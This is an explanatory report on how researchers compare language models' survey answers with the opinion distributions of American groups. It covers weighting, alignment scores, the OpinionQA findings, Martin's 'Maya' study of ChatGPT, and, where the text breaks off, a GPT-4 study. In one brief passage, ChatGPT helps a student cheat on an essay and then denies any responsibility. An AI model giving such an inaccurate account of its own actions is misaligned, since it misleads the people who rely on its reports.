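# Do language models answer surveys like liberal Americans or like the American public?

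## Opinion distributions and how a model's answers are compared with them

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict the next word. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A researcher can give a model a multiple-choice question from an opinion survey, such as one on gun laws, and record its answer. Polling organisations have already asked thousands of Americans the same question, so the researcher can compare the model's answer with those of the public and of groups such as liberals and conservatives. In this report, "liberals" are people who place themselves on the left of American politics. The comparison can show whether models' answers are closer to those of liberals than to those of American adults as a whole.

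Researchers compare the opinion distributions of models and populations. A population's opinion distribution is the share of people who choose each answer to a question, and a model's is the probability it assigns to each answer. The opinion distribution of all US adults, which pollsters estimate from a weighted national sample, is called the representative distribution.

Researchers hold three views on whether language models answer surveys like liberal Americans. Some think the liberal lean is real, and that many models, without further instructions, give answers that are more common among liberals than among other Americans. Others think the match is partly an artefact of the test, because a model that has to pick a letter from a list may be responding to the letters and the list as much as to the issue. A third group thinks a model can reproduce the public's answers if asked in the right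 way, so its unprompted answers are a poor guide to what it has learned about Americans. These views can all be partly right. Their supporters often measure different things, and each view is hard to judge without knowing what the researchers asked the model for and how they scored the reply.

### The surveys

Four American surveys supply most of the human answers. One is the American Trends Panel, a standing group of about 10,000 adults who answer questions online or by telephone for the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation. Pew recruits them by writing to a random sample of postal addresses. In the August 2026 round, 5,166 of the 5,602 panelists sampled responded (92%), which gives a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points (Pew Research Center, *The American Trends Panel survey methodology*, 2026). The response rate falls to 3% when it also counts everyone who ignored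 the first letter, declined to join or later dropped out. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built the OpinionQA dataset from 1,498 of the panel's questions in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which introduced the alignment score defined below.

The General Social Survey, run by NORC at the University of Chicago, has tracked American attitudes since 1972. It covers adults living in households who can take the survey in English or Spanish, and an interview lasts 90 minutes on average. In 2024 it completed 3,309 interviews in its main sample, with a response rate of about 45%. Nearly all interviews used to be face to face. Because of the pandemic, the 2021 survey took place mostly on the web, and the two since then have mixed web, telephone and in-person interviews. The survey's *What's New in 2024* therefore warns that differences between these recent years and earlier ones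 may come from the change in method rather than a change in opinion.

The American National Election Studies (ANES) interview the same people before and after an election. The *2024 Time Series Study* includes 5,521 pre-election interviews and 4,964 post-election reinterviews. Its new samples represent eligible voters, not all adults, so they exclude non-citizens.

The Cooperative Election Study is by far the largest of the four, with about 60,000 adults in an election year. According to its *About & Methodology* page, the polling company YouGov draws a random target sample from census data, then matches each person in it with the most similar member of its own panel of volunteers, based on voter registration, age, race, gender and education. The respondents are therefore not recruited at random, but the method is cheaper than true random sampling, and the large sample lets researchers look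 at fairly narrow groups.

No sample matches the country exactly, so researchers correct for the differences by weighting. A respondent's weight is the number of people in the population that the respondent stands for. Soler, in *The issue with analyzing small groups in large-N surveys*, gives an example from the Cooperative Election Study. Men made up 53% of the blood donors in the sample but 46% in the blood centres' own figures. Multiplying every male donor's weight by 46/53, or about 0.87, brings men's share down towards 46%. This also changes the balance of races, so the analyst then adjusts for race, which changes the balance of the sexes again. In a process called raking, the analyst repeats the adjustments for each characteristic until every share settles close to its target.

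Political weights matter most here, because if too many Democrats answer a survey, the public appears more liberal than it is, and a liberal-leaning model appears more representative than it is. According to Pew Research Center's *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote*, college graduates who are Democrats or lean that way are more likely than others to stay active in its panel. Pew has weighted the panel by party since 2014 and by past presidential vote since June 2025. Adding past vote changed little. In two 2025 surveys, 182 of 184 estimates moved by one point or less, and the political ones that moved tended to move towards the Republicans. An error of a point is small compared with the gap between liberals and conservatives on any contested issue, so the older Pew surveys in OpinionQA can still be used for comparison.

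To get a group's opinion distribution, researchers keep only the respondents who belong to the group, add up the weights of those who chose each answer, and divide by the group's total weight:

share of group choosing answer *a* = (weights of members who chose *a*) ÷ (weights of all members)

Researchers assign people to political groups based on how they describe themselves. Pew offers five labels, from "very conservative" to "very liberal", and the General Social Survey offers seven, from "extremely liberal" to "extremely conservative" (RDocumentation). Researchers can form narrower groups by combining several traits. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) combined five ideological labels with two genders and two racial categories to make twenty groups from the Cooperative Election Study.

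Survey estimates for groups are less reliable than national ones, partly because groups are small. In Pew's August 2026 survey, the margin of error was 7.5 points for the 252 respondents born in 2001 or later and 1.6 points for the whole sample. Also, weights that make a sample match the nation may not make each group in it match the real group. When Soler reweighted the military personnel in the Cooperative Election Study to match official statistics on who serves, the share calling themselves conservative rose from 43% to 53%. The same check isn't possible for liberals or conservatives, because there is no official count of them.

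### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Developers build a language model in two phases. In the first, they train it on text from the internet, books and other sources to predict how a passage continues. The result is a base model, which continues text with no particular disposition to help anyone. Given a survey question, it continues the page as such pages usually continue, so the probabilities it assigns to the answers reflect the mixture of people who wrote its training text.

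The second phase, post-training, produces an instruction-tuned model, which follows requests and behaves like an assistant. Nearly everyone who uses a chat assistant is using a model of this kind. Post-training usually has several stages, and *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on an openly documented family of models, describes a common order. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Next, in preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. Finally, in reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. People supply some of the examples and ratings, and other models supply the rest.

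Comparing a base model with its tuned version shows what tuning changed. Outsiders cannot do this with most commercial models, because the company releases only the finished version. Some open developers publish a copy of the model after every training stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared six base models with their finished versions and, for three of them, OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus, used these copies to follow the change stage by stage.

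Post-training makes a model's output more uniform, whatever its effect on the model's politics. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traced this loss of variety through the Olmo 3 family, testing 13 models on 15 tasks. Supervised fine-tuning caused more of the loss in models tuned to reason at length, while preference tuning caused more of it in models tuned for conversation. A model whose answers hardly vary cannot resemble a divided public, even though uniformity alone doesn't make it liberal or conservative.

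### Default answers, personas and predictions

One can ask a model for three different things, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

A model's default answer is the one it gives when the prompt names no person or group to imitate. Santurkar and colleagues obtained default answers by showing the model only the survey question and its lettered options. Prompting it this way is the closest equivalent to asking a person "What do you think?", and the answers are the most relevant to what ordinary users encounter.

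In persona prompting, a researcher tells the model to answer as a person with stated traits, such as age, race and party. Santurkar and colleagues did this in three ways: they put an earlier survey question before the new one with the party already filled in, added a short biographical statement, or told the model to pretend to be, for example, a Democrat. Repeating this with many personas, in proportion to how common such people are, produces a sample of synthetic respondents that can replace or supplement real ones.

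In direct prediction, the model states what percentage of a population would choose each answer, without taking on a persona. The wording can differ only slightly from that of a persona prompt, as it does in Gong and colleagues' study. In their persona prompt, they ask the model for the opinion of one individual, picked at random from a group such as liberal white women, as a score on a scale. For direct prediction, they ask for the distribution of opinions in the same group, as percentages adding up to 100.

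The three requests test different abilities. A pollster who votes Democratic might hold a liberal view of gun control, have a caricatured impression of a Republican voter, and still give an excellent estimate of the percentage of Republicans who favour background checks. The same combination can occur in a model. A liberal default answer is therefore no evidence that the model would predict the public badly, and a good prediction does not show that the default answer is neutral. Some studies mix the requests. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) told each model that it was a political scientist predicting how one described individual would respond, which is a persona task framed as a prediction.

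### Getting a distribution out of a model

A survey measures the spread of opinion by collecting one answer from each of thousands of people. Researchers studying a model's default answers have only one model, so they have to find the spread within it. They do this in two ways.

The first method is to read the probabilities of the answer letters. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The researcher shows the model a question with options A to D and looks up the probabilities of those four letters as the next token. Suppose they are 0.36, 0.18, 0.04 and 0.02. They add up to 0.60, and the other 0.40 belongs to tokens that are not answers, such as "The" or "I". Dividing each by 0.60 gives an opinion distribution of about 60%, 30%, 7% and 3%. Santurkar and colleagues leave out the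 option to refuse and compare refusal rates separately, because "Refused" has no natural place on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all".

The method is fast and exact, but it has weaknesses. Companies often reveal probabilities for only the most likely tokens (20 for OpenAI, according to Ahnert and colleagues), so an unlikely option may have no visible probability. First-token probabilities can also be misleading when a model tends to open with words such as "My answer is", because the letter that is most likely at the start may not be the one the model goes on to write.

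The other way is to ask the question many times and count the answers. Models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 1, the model picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities. At 0, it always picks the most likely token, so repeating the question adds no information. This approach works with any model, including one that reasons in writing before it answers, but it takes more queries and introduces sampling error. If a model's true probability of choosing an option is 50%, the measured share will typically be off by about 11 percentage points with 20 tries and by 3 to 4 with 200.

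When a model replies immediately with a single letter at temperature 1, the two methods converge as the question is repeated, because the share of replies giving each letter approaches that letter's probability. Both methods measure how much one model's replies vary. It is far from obvious that this variation should resemble the differences among millions of people, and in practice it often does not. Letter probabilities are usually much more concentrated on a few answers than human opinion is. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) gives this as a reason for using stated percentages instead.

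*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) shows that the sharpness can occur even when a model has the right percentages. The researchers told models to simulate the flip of a biased coin and gave the chance of heads in the prompt. The probabilities that the models assigned to the token for heads were far from the stated chance. The results were much closer when the models stated the distribution in words or wrote out 30 flips in a single reply.

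### The Wasserstein distance and the alignment score

Comparing two opinion distributions requires a measure of how far apart they are. Most survey questions have ordered answers, such as "strongly favour", "somewhat favour", "somewhat oppose" and "strongly oppose". A good measure should treat the difference between "strongly favour" and "somewhat favour" as smaller than the difference between "strongly favour" and "strongly oppose".

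The Wasserstein distance takes the order of the answers into account. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the answer scale. On a question with four answers, moving 20% of the probability from the first answer to the second takes 0.2 units of work, and moving it to the fourth takes 0.6.

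When neighbouring answers lie one step apart, nobody has to search for the cheapest way of moving the earth. Take the cumulative shares of each distribution: the share on answer 1, the share on answers 1 and 2 together, and so on. The Wasserstein distance is the sum of the absolute differences between them:

*W* = |*F*₁ − *G*₁| + |*F*₂ − *G*₂| + … + |*F*ₙ₋₁ − *G*ₙ₋₁|

Here *F*ₖ and *G*ₖ are the shares of the two distributions that fall on the first *k* answers, and *n* is the number of answers. The formula works because the difference between *F*ₖ and *G*ₖ is the probability that must move between answers *k* and *k* + 1 to turn one distribution into the other. If one distribution has 50% on the first two answers and the other has 80%, then 30% of the probability must move between answers 2 and 3, whatever else moves.

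The largest possible distance is *n* − 1, which occurs when one distribution sits entirely on the first answer and the other entirely on the last. Santurkar and colleagues divide by this maximum and subtract the result from one:

alignment score = 1 − *W* ÷ (*n* − 1), averaged over all questions

A score of 1 means the model's answers are distributed exactly like the group's, and 0 means the two are at opposite ends of the scale on every question. On a yes-or-no question, the score is one minus the difference between the model's share of "yes" answers and the group's. Some questions list an option such as "neither good nor bad" last, but Santurkar and colleagues place it at the midpoint of the other options. "Alignment" here means resemblance to a particular group of people, so a high score is not necessarily good.

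The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a more familiar measure in machine learning. For each answer, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares and weights it by the share in the first distribution, then adds up the results. It has two drawbacks here. The first is that it doesn't depend on the order of the answers. Suppose a group answers 50/30/10/10, while one model answers 50/10/30/10 and another 50/10/10/30. Both models have put 20% of their probability in the wrong place, the first by one step and the second by two. The divergence of the group from either model is 0.22 in natural logarithms, but the Wasserstein distances are 0.2 and 0.4. The second drawback is that the divergence becomes infinite if a model gives no probability to an answer that some people chose, and instruction-tuned models come close to doing this all the time.

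Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, is always finite but also ignores the order of the answers. It suits questions whose answers have no order, such as which candidate someone voted for, so Ahnert and colleagues use it for vote choice and the Wasserstein distance for attitude scales. Meister and colleagues use total variation throughout, and lower numbers mean a better match, so their figures are not directly comparable with alignment scores.

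Two simpler quantities describe a single distribution. The modal answer is the most common one. Entropy measures how evenly the answers are spread, and is calculated by multiplying each answer's share by the logarithm of its inverse and adding up the results. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and the entropy of a four-option question ranges from 0 bits, when everyone agrees, to 2 bits, when all four answers are equally common. Entropy does not measure which side a distribution favours.

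Entropy can show how little a model's answers vary. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gave five open-ended survey tasks to four small instruction-tuned models, 200 times in each condition. Paraphrasing the prompt raised the entropy of the answers by about 1.4 bits on average, while surface changes that kept the prompt's meaning raised it by almost nothing. Repeating a prompt 200 times in the same words may therefore produce nearly the same answer each time.

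### A question with four answers

An invented survey question has four options, ordered from most liberal (1) to most conservative (4). Liberals' answers split 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% across the options, and conservatives' answers split 10%, 10%, 30% and 50%. If, for simplicity, the public is half liberal and half conservative, its answers split 30%, 20%, 20% and 30%.

The example also includes three models. The first always chooses option 1. The second splits its answers evenly between the two middle options, 0/50/50/0. The third spreads its answers evenly across all four, 25/25/25/25, as a model would if it picked letters at random.

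For the model that always chooses option 1, the cumulative shares are 1, 1 and 1; for liberals, they are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The differences are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.8. Dividing by 3, the largest possible distance, gives 0.267, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 0.733 with liberals. The same steps produce the rest of the table.

| | Answers (%) | Mean | Modal answer | Entropy (bits) | Score with liberals | Score with conservatives | Score with the public |
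|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 50/30/10/10 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.69 | 1 | 0.533 | 0.767 |
| Conservatives | 10/10/30/50 | 3.2 | 4 | 1.69 | 0.533 | 1 | 0.767 |
| The public | 30/20/20/30 | 2.5 | 1 and 4 tie | 1.97 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 1 |
| Model: always option 1 | 100/0/0/0 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0.733 | 0.267 | 0.500 |
| Model: middle options | 0/50/50/0 | 2.5 | 2 and 3 tie | 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.800 |
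| Model: even spread | 25/25/25/25 | 2.5 | all tie | 2.00 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.967 |

Comparing means, modal answers and full distributions leads to different conclusions about the same three models. By means, the middle-option model matches the public perfectly, since both average 2.5. Yet it never gives either of the two answers that 60% of the public chose, and its alignment score with the public is only 0.80. By modal answers, the model that always chooses option 1 matches liberals perfectly, because option 1 is their most common answer. By full distributions, the model with an even spread matches both groups best. It scores 0.967 with the public and 0.767 with liberals, compared with 0.733 with liberals for the model that always chooses option 1.

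In the last comparison, half of liberals do not choose option 1, so a model that always chooses it loses points for each of them. A model with no opinion, which spreads its answers evenly, loses fewer points because an even spread is never very far from any distribution. On a four-option question, its score is always at least 0.5. A respectable score is therefore weak evidence that a model reflects any group's views, and a model with a very strong liberal lean can still get a mediocre score with liberals.

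"Closer to liberals" can therefore mean closer to liberals than to other groups, or closer to liberals than another model is. The model that always chooses option 1 is closer to liberals than to the public, with scores of 0.733 and 0.500, and much closer to liberals than to conservatives. Comparing one model's scores with different groups shows which direction it leans. But the same model is further from liberals than the even-spread model is, and comparing different models' scores with one group mixes direction with spread. If tuning makes a model's answers much less varied, its scores with every group, including liberals, can fall even while its answers move to the left.

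Some researchers deal with this by reporting the components separately. Gong and colleagues report the difference in means, the difference in spread (as a standard deviation) and the normalised Wasserstein distance, and they found that the same change to a prompt can improve some of these measures and worsen another. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, predict percentages for each of their twenty groups on 84 policy questions. In some prompts, they also asked for a one-sentence justification before the figures. This brought the spread closer to the human one and slightly reduced the overall distance, but it moved the predicted mean slightly further from the true one. The effects were tiny, between 4% and 10% of the normal variation in each measure.

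## The first evidence that models answer like liberal Americans

The claim that language models answer surveys like liberal Americans goes back to two studies from 2023. Santurkar and colleagues gave nine models the questions in their OpinionQA dataset and compared the answers with those of the public and 60 groups within it. John Levi Martin, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, had ChatGPT answer the General Social Survey as a person it had made up. Developers have since replaced all the models in both studies, so the results may not hold for today's assistants.

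Santurkar and colleagues cite earlier work in which models took positions typical of the American left on gun rights and in political quizzes. Such tests compare a model with the dominant view on each side, while a survey with thousands of respondents also shows how much people on the same side disagree.

### The questions and the models

The 1,498 questions in OpinionQA come from 15 polls that Pew ran between April 2017 and July 2021. Each poll had its own theme, such as guns, race, driverless vehicles, trust in science or family life, and about 2,500 to 10,200 respondents. Some questions touch on partisan disputes, but many do not, such as those about how often voice assistants respond accurately and how much people trust their partner to handle money responsibly. Santurkar and colleagues changed the wording as little as they could. They rewrote questions that referred to an earlier one,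 so that each could stand alone, and dropped those whose wording depended on the respondent's previous answer.

Four of the nine models were base models: ada and davinci from OpenAI, and j1-grande and j1-jumbo from AI21 Labs, an Israeli company. The other five had further training with human input. These were AI21's j1-grande-v2-beta and OpenAI's text-ada-001, text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The smallest model, ada, had 350 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the largest, j1-jumbo, had 178 billion. The companies did not fully describe their training, and Santurkar and colleagues warn that some of the supposed base models may also have been tuned.

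Most of the evidence for a liberal lean comes from text-davinci-003. OpenAI trained this model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses scores derived from people's ratings. It had trained the model's two predecessors with supervised fine-tuning. Text-davinci-003 preceded ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022.

Later chat assistants often decline to take sides, but text-davinci-003 rarely refused to answer these multiple-choice questions. It put 2.0% of its probability on the option to refuse, which 1.5% of Pew's respondents chose. The base models put more on that option, with 17% for ada and 21% for j1-grande.

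### Scores with liberals, conservatives and the public

The table shows the alignment scores of three OpenAI models with Pew's five ideological groups.

| Group | ada (base) | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.711 |

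Both base models match moderates best, and ada is slightly closer to conservatives than to liberals. The tuned model, text-davinci-003, scores lower with every group, but the difference is smallest for liberals. Compared with ada, it scores 0.150 lower with very conservative people and 0.077 lower with liberals. Compared with davinci, which is similar in size, it scores 0.111 lower with very conservative people and 0.053 lower with liberals. The party scores show the same change. Ada scores almost the same with Republicans (0.805) as with Democrats (0.804), while text-davinci-003 scores 0.679 with Republicans and 0.718 with Democrats.

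*The Politics of Language Models*, the education company DeepLearning.AI's summary of the study, gives the models' similarity scores with the public as a whole. The tuned model, text-davinci-003, was closer to liberals (0.721) than to the public (0.700), while the base model, davinci, was closer to the public (0.791) than to liberals (0.774).

The gap of 0.021 is modest but far from negligible on a measure that allows only small gaps. The distance from a model to the public cannot be greater than the distance from the model to liberals plus the distance from liberals to the public. The model's scores with liberals and with the public therefore cannot differ by more than the distance between those two groups. According to *The Politics of Language Models*, the average group in the study scored 0.949 with the public, and the most distant group scored 0.865. The largest possible gap is therefore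 0.051 for a group at the average distance and 0.135 for the most distant group. Averaging over all 1,498 questions also dilutes any political lean, because liberals and conservatives have little reason to differ on many of them.

The same figures show that the models matched no group closely. All 60 human groups were closer to the public than any of the nine models was. For comparison, Santurkar and colleagues also measured agreement between pairs of groups on contested topics. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats agree with Republicans on climate change, or agnostics with Orthodox Christians on abortion. Text-davinci-003 was closer to liberals than to other Americans, but its average distance from liberals was still 0.279, about twice the distance between the public and its least typical group.

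Other models also scored low when compared with the public. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) applied the same measure to nine more models, including Meta's Llama 2 models and versions of GPT-3.5, on a subset of Pew questions. Their scores fell in the same range, and the largest Llama 2 base model came closest to the public.

### How far the lean extended beyond one model

Some of the difference between davinci and text-davinci-003 could come from the underlying model rather than from human feedback. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on a different model, code-davinci-002, and text-davinci-003 is an improved version of text-davinci-002.

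AI21's models offer a better comparison, because j1-grande-v2-beta is a tuned version of j1-grande. The tuned model scored 0.778 with very conservative people, compared with 0.805 for j1-grande, and 0.788 with liberals, compared with 0.786. This is a small shift in the liberal direction, and the tuned model still matched moderates best. Santurkar and colleagues describe the tuned model as behaving much like a base model.

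OpenAI's smallest models showed no such shift. text-ada-001 scored about 0.10 to 0.12 lower than ada with all five groups, and it remained slightly closer to conservatives (0.707) than to liberals (0.696). text-davinci-001 scored practically the same with moderates and liberals. Only text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 scored highest with liberals, so the study's general remark that OpenAI's tuned models align more with liberals fits those two much better than the others. text-davinci-002, which OpenAI tuned on written demonstrations without reinforcement learning from human feedback, already leaned liberal, but less than text-davinci-003. The difference between liberals and very conservative people was 0.033 for text-davinci-002 and 0.060 for text-davinci-003.

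The pattern extended beyond ideology to income, education and religion. The base models tended to match people with lower incomes and less education, while the tuned model, text-davinci-003, matched the highly educated best. It scored 0.716 with people who had postgraduate degrees and 0.684 with those who had not finished high school, while the base model ada scored 0.800 and 0.835. Text-davinci-003 was also closer to agnostics (0.716) than to Protestants (0.694), while ada was closer to Protestants. These traits overlap among real Americans, so separate scores for each trait don't show whether the tuned model had moved towards liberals as such or towards educated, secular people who are often liberal. Of the traits mentioned here, ideology produced the largest differences.

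Santurkar and colleagues point out that this profile resembles that of the people OpenAI paid to rate answers for InstructGPT, an earlier tuned model. Those raters were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were 65 or older. The researchers do not conclude that the raters caused the lean, because OpenAI has not published the data or described the workforce behind its commercial models.

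### Changes to the prompt

The layout of a question can affect a language model's answers, so the researchers repeated the test with the answer options in random order. A question that ran from "a great deal" to "not at all" might now start with "not too much". In this version, text-davinci-003 scored 0.682 with the public, 0.708 with liberals and 0.639 with very conservative people. All three scores fell, but the gap between liberals and the public grew from 0.021 to 0.026. Liberals also became the best match for text-davinci-001. So these models' liberal lean did not depend on the liberal answer coming first or last.

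The size of the scores was less stable. On 500 of the questions, the researchers added an example of the format and an instruction to pick one option. Davinci's score with the public rose from 0.793 to 0.852, and text-davinci-003's fell from 0.699 to 0.684. Santurkar and colleagues call such changes small fluctuations and stress that the overall trends held. That is fair for the direction of the lean, but davinci's change of 0.059 is almost three times the gap between liberals and the public. A difference of a few hundredths between two models therefore means little unless the prompts were identical.

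All of these prompts were multiple choice, but people seldom ask an assistant to choose from lettered answers. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether the liberal lean would also appear in conversation or longer answers.

### The most common answer without the disagreement

text-davinci-003 scored low in large part because its answers varied so little. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, whereas people disagree even within their own political camp. Its answer was more divided than usual on one question in the study, about how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. When prompted to answer as a Democrat, the model put 55% of its probability on "a great deal" and 45% on "a fair amount", but gave the other two answers only about two chances in a million.

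The researchers therefore checked whether the model was unlike every group or was always giving some group's most common answer. They built an artificial version of each ideological group in which nearly everyone gives the group's most common answer. They did this with temperature scaling, which at their setting amounts to raising each answer's share to the thousandth power and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. For example, the invented liberals who split 50/30/10/10 would become a group that answers 100/0/0/0, and a model that always picks option 1 would match that group perfectly.

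Of the nine models, only text-davinci-003 gave answers close to the most common ones among liberals and moderates on contentious topics. For example, it assigned more than 99% probability to approval of Joe Biden. Santurkar and colleagues call this a caricature of liberals because it reproduces their most common opinion and leaves out the minority who disagree.

text-davinci-003 seems to represent Democrats very well if we compare only the most common answer to each question, but its full distribution of answers matches theirs badly and everyone else's worse. A person who asks the model one question will usually get the answer that liberals or moderates most often give. Its answers provide almost no information, however, about how liberals divide on an issue.

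### Religion, and the groups that all models matched poorly

The model was not liberal on everything. Santurkar and colleagues sorted the questions into 23 broad topics and counted how often the ideological group that a model matched best on a topic was also the one it matched best overall. Most models had fairly low consistency by this measure. Although text-davinci-003 was among the most consistent, both it and text-davinci-002 aligned with conservatives on religion. The evidence for this exception is limited, because the dataset has only about a dozen questions on religion.

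The study also names groups that make up a sizeable part of the population but that all nine models represented poorly: people aged 65 and over, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. Older and more religious Americans tend to be more conservative, but the individual scores do not fit well with a liberal lean because the disadvantage is clearer in the base models. The base model ada scored 0.800 with people aged 65 and over and 0.828 with people under 30, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.698 and 0.700. text-davinci-003 also scored 0.694 with widowed people and 0.699 with people who had never married. Its score was somewhat lower with people who attend services more than once a week, at 0.689, than with those who go a few times a year, at 0.705.

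Tuning thus lowered the scores of both old and young people and brought them closer together. The models represented older people poorly even before the liberal lean appeared, which suggests that the problem comes at least partly from the text on which developers train base models. Santurkar and colleagues note that all the base models had learned from snapshots of the internet and so imitated similar pools of writers.

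### Telling the models whom to imitate

If a model's default answers lean liberal, naming another group in the prompt might correct this. Santurkar and colleagues tested this with 22 groups, including liberals, conservatives, Republicans, Black Americans, Muslims and people earning less than $30,000 a year. They used 500 questions on which these groups often disagree, and tried all three of their persona prompts for each group.

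Most models moved closer to a group when the prompt named it, but ada did not. The improvements were modest and similar in size for all groups, so the models still matched some groups better than others. As Santurkar and colleagues explain in the policy brief, a model that starts out closer to liberals than to conservatives becomes somewhat better at imitating both but remains better at imitating liberals.

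| Model | As conservatives | As moderates | As liberals |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (base) | 0.845 | 0.860 | 0.828 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (tuned) | 0.852 | 0.870 | 0.838 |
| text-davinci-002 (tuned) | 0.798 | 0.799 | 0.824 |
| text-davinci-003 (tuned) | 0.748 | 0.755 | 0.773 |

The table gives four models' scores for each group when the prompt named that group. The model text-davinci-003 imitated liberals better than it imitated any other group on the ideological scale, but the base model davinci scored 0.055 higher for liberals. A liberal lean in the default answers did not make a model good at reproducing liberal opinion. Tuning did not rule out a good result, since AI21's tuned model scored highest of the nine models for all three groups.

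Scores for Democrats and Republicans could differ only slightly. They were 0.817 and 0.812 with text-davinci-002, and 0.767 and 0.748 with text-davinci-003. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-002 had the smallest gaps across groups after steering.

For each question, the researchers kept whichever of the three prompts came closest to the group's real answers. A pollster who does not yet know the answers cannot choose the prompt this way, so the scores overstate what the models could do in practice. The reported improvement from prompting also does not measure the effect of the prompt. *The Politics of Language Models* says that prompting text-davinci-003 to answer like a Democrat raised its score with Democrats from 0.718 to 0.767, but the lower figure comes from all 1,498 questions and the higher one from the 500 contested questions.

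The test found that naming a group was not enough to make these models reproduce its opinions. It used only three short prompts, each giving the model a single trait. A prompt that also included a conservative's age, religion and place of residence might work better.

### An imagined respondent called Maya

Martin's study, *The Ethico-Political Universe of ChatGPT* (2023), used a different model and a very different method. Martin concluded that ChatGPT had a "measurably left position" in politics and a social position among the privileged. ChatGPT usually tried to avoid questions about its political opinions, so Martin could not simply ask it the survey questions and record its answers.

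*ChatGPT justifies liberal leanings with its own values, researcher reports* (2023), from the university press that publishes the journal, describes the procedure. Martin started with a conversation about cheating, in which he described a student who had asked the chatbot to write an essay for her and showed ChatGPT that it had complied. ChatGPT still denied responsibility, on the grounds that it was unable to behave unethically. Martin took this to mean that the chatbot presented itself as a highly moral actor, and decided to find out which values accompanied that self-presentation.

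Martin then asked ChatGPT questions about values and told it to imagine a person who held the values it had described. ChatGPT came up with Maya, a 35-year-old software engineer from a middle-class family in an American suburb, who prizes self-direction, achievement, creativity and independence. Martin had ChatGPT answer questions from the General Social Survey as Maya would, then plotted her answers alongside those of people who took the survey in 2021.

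Maya's position was close to that of more educated people who are more likely to move house, and far from that of people with little education who had stayed in their home towns. On religion, her answers matched those of more liberal respondents. After more prompting, ChatGPT also answered that Maya would have voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016, but Martin left this out of his analysis.

Santurkar and colleagues found much the same profile for text-davinci-003: liberal, educated and not very religious. The agreement strengthens the finding somewhat, because the surveys and methods differed. But the two results are not fully independent, because OpenAI produced both models within a short time of each other and trained both with human feedback.

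Maya's answers can indicate a political direction. If a model is free to choose a respondent and comes up with one on the liberal side of the sample, this is a sign that it associates the values it professes with liberal opinions. Martin called the choice of Maya "anecdata", and said the results mattered less as proof that ChatGPT "is" liberal than for showing that talk of values could lead it to take positions it would otherwise avoid.

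However, a single respondent does not have an opinion distribution, so we cannot use one to judge whether a model matches the public. Suppose 60% of Americans answer yes to a question and 40% answer no. A respondent who says yes gets an alignment score of 0.60 with the public, and one who says no gets 0.40, so no individual can score above 0.60, whatever their politics. Every real person in the General Social Survey would look unrepresentative by this standard, and many of them are presumably as liberal and educated as Maya.

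It is also unclear how typical Maya was of the people ChatGPT might have imagined. A second conversation could have produced a nurse in Ohio or a retired teacher, with different opinions. To get a distribution, a researcher would have to repeat the whole procedure many times, starting with the questions about values, and count the answers of all the characters. Repeating only the survey with Maya would measure how consistently ChatGPT plays one character.

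Martin wanted ChatGPT's "own internal logic", rather than a character it was asked to imagine, to determine its place on the scale from liberal to conservative. Yet his method still involves a character, Maya, although ChatGPT picked her. Her answers may therefore reflect what the model had learned about the opinions of software engineers in their thirties as much as the values she started with. One could separate the two by asking ChatGPT to answer as someone with Maya's values but a different job, age and home town.

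## Tests of newer models, and where the liberal lean comes from

Since 2023, researchers have tested dozens of newer models from many companies, and nearly all lean liberal, as text-davinci-003 did. Researchers gave the models different tasks and defined liberals differently, so the size of the lean is less certain than its direction.

### GPT-4 as an average American

*Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 accurately portrays the average American. It used Pew's political typology quiz, which sorts Americans into nine political groups, and took the human answers from a 2021 round of the American Trends Panel. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 completed the quiz 200 times, with the questions in a new order each time. The prompt told it to answer as a hypothetical average American and added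 that the answers would not count as ChatGPT's own opinions. Because of this persona prompt, the results show how the model portrays the public, not its default answers.

The researchers classified respondents as left-wing or right-wing using a quiz question that asked them to rate Joe Biden and Donald Trump from 0 to 100. Left-wing respondents gave Biden at least 70 and Trump at most 15, and right-wing respondents did the reverse. A progressive who gave Biden 60 belonged to neither group. The study's "left" therefore consists of committed Biden supporters, who only partly overlap with self-described liberals.

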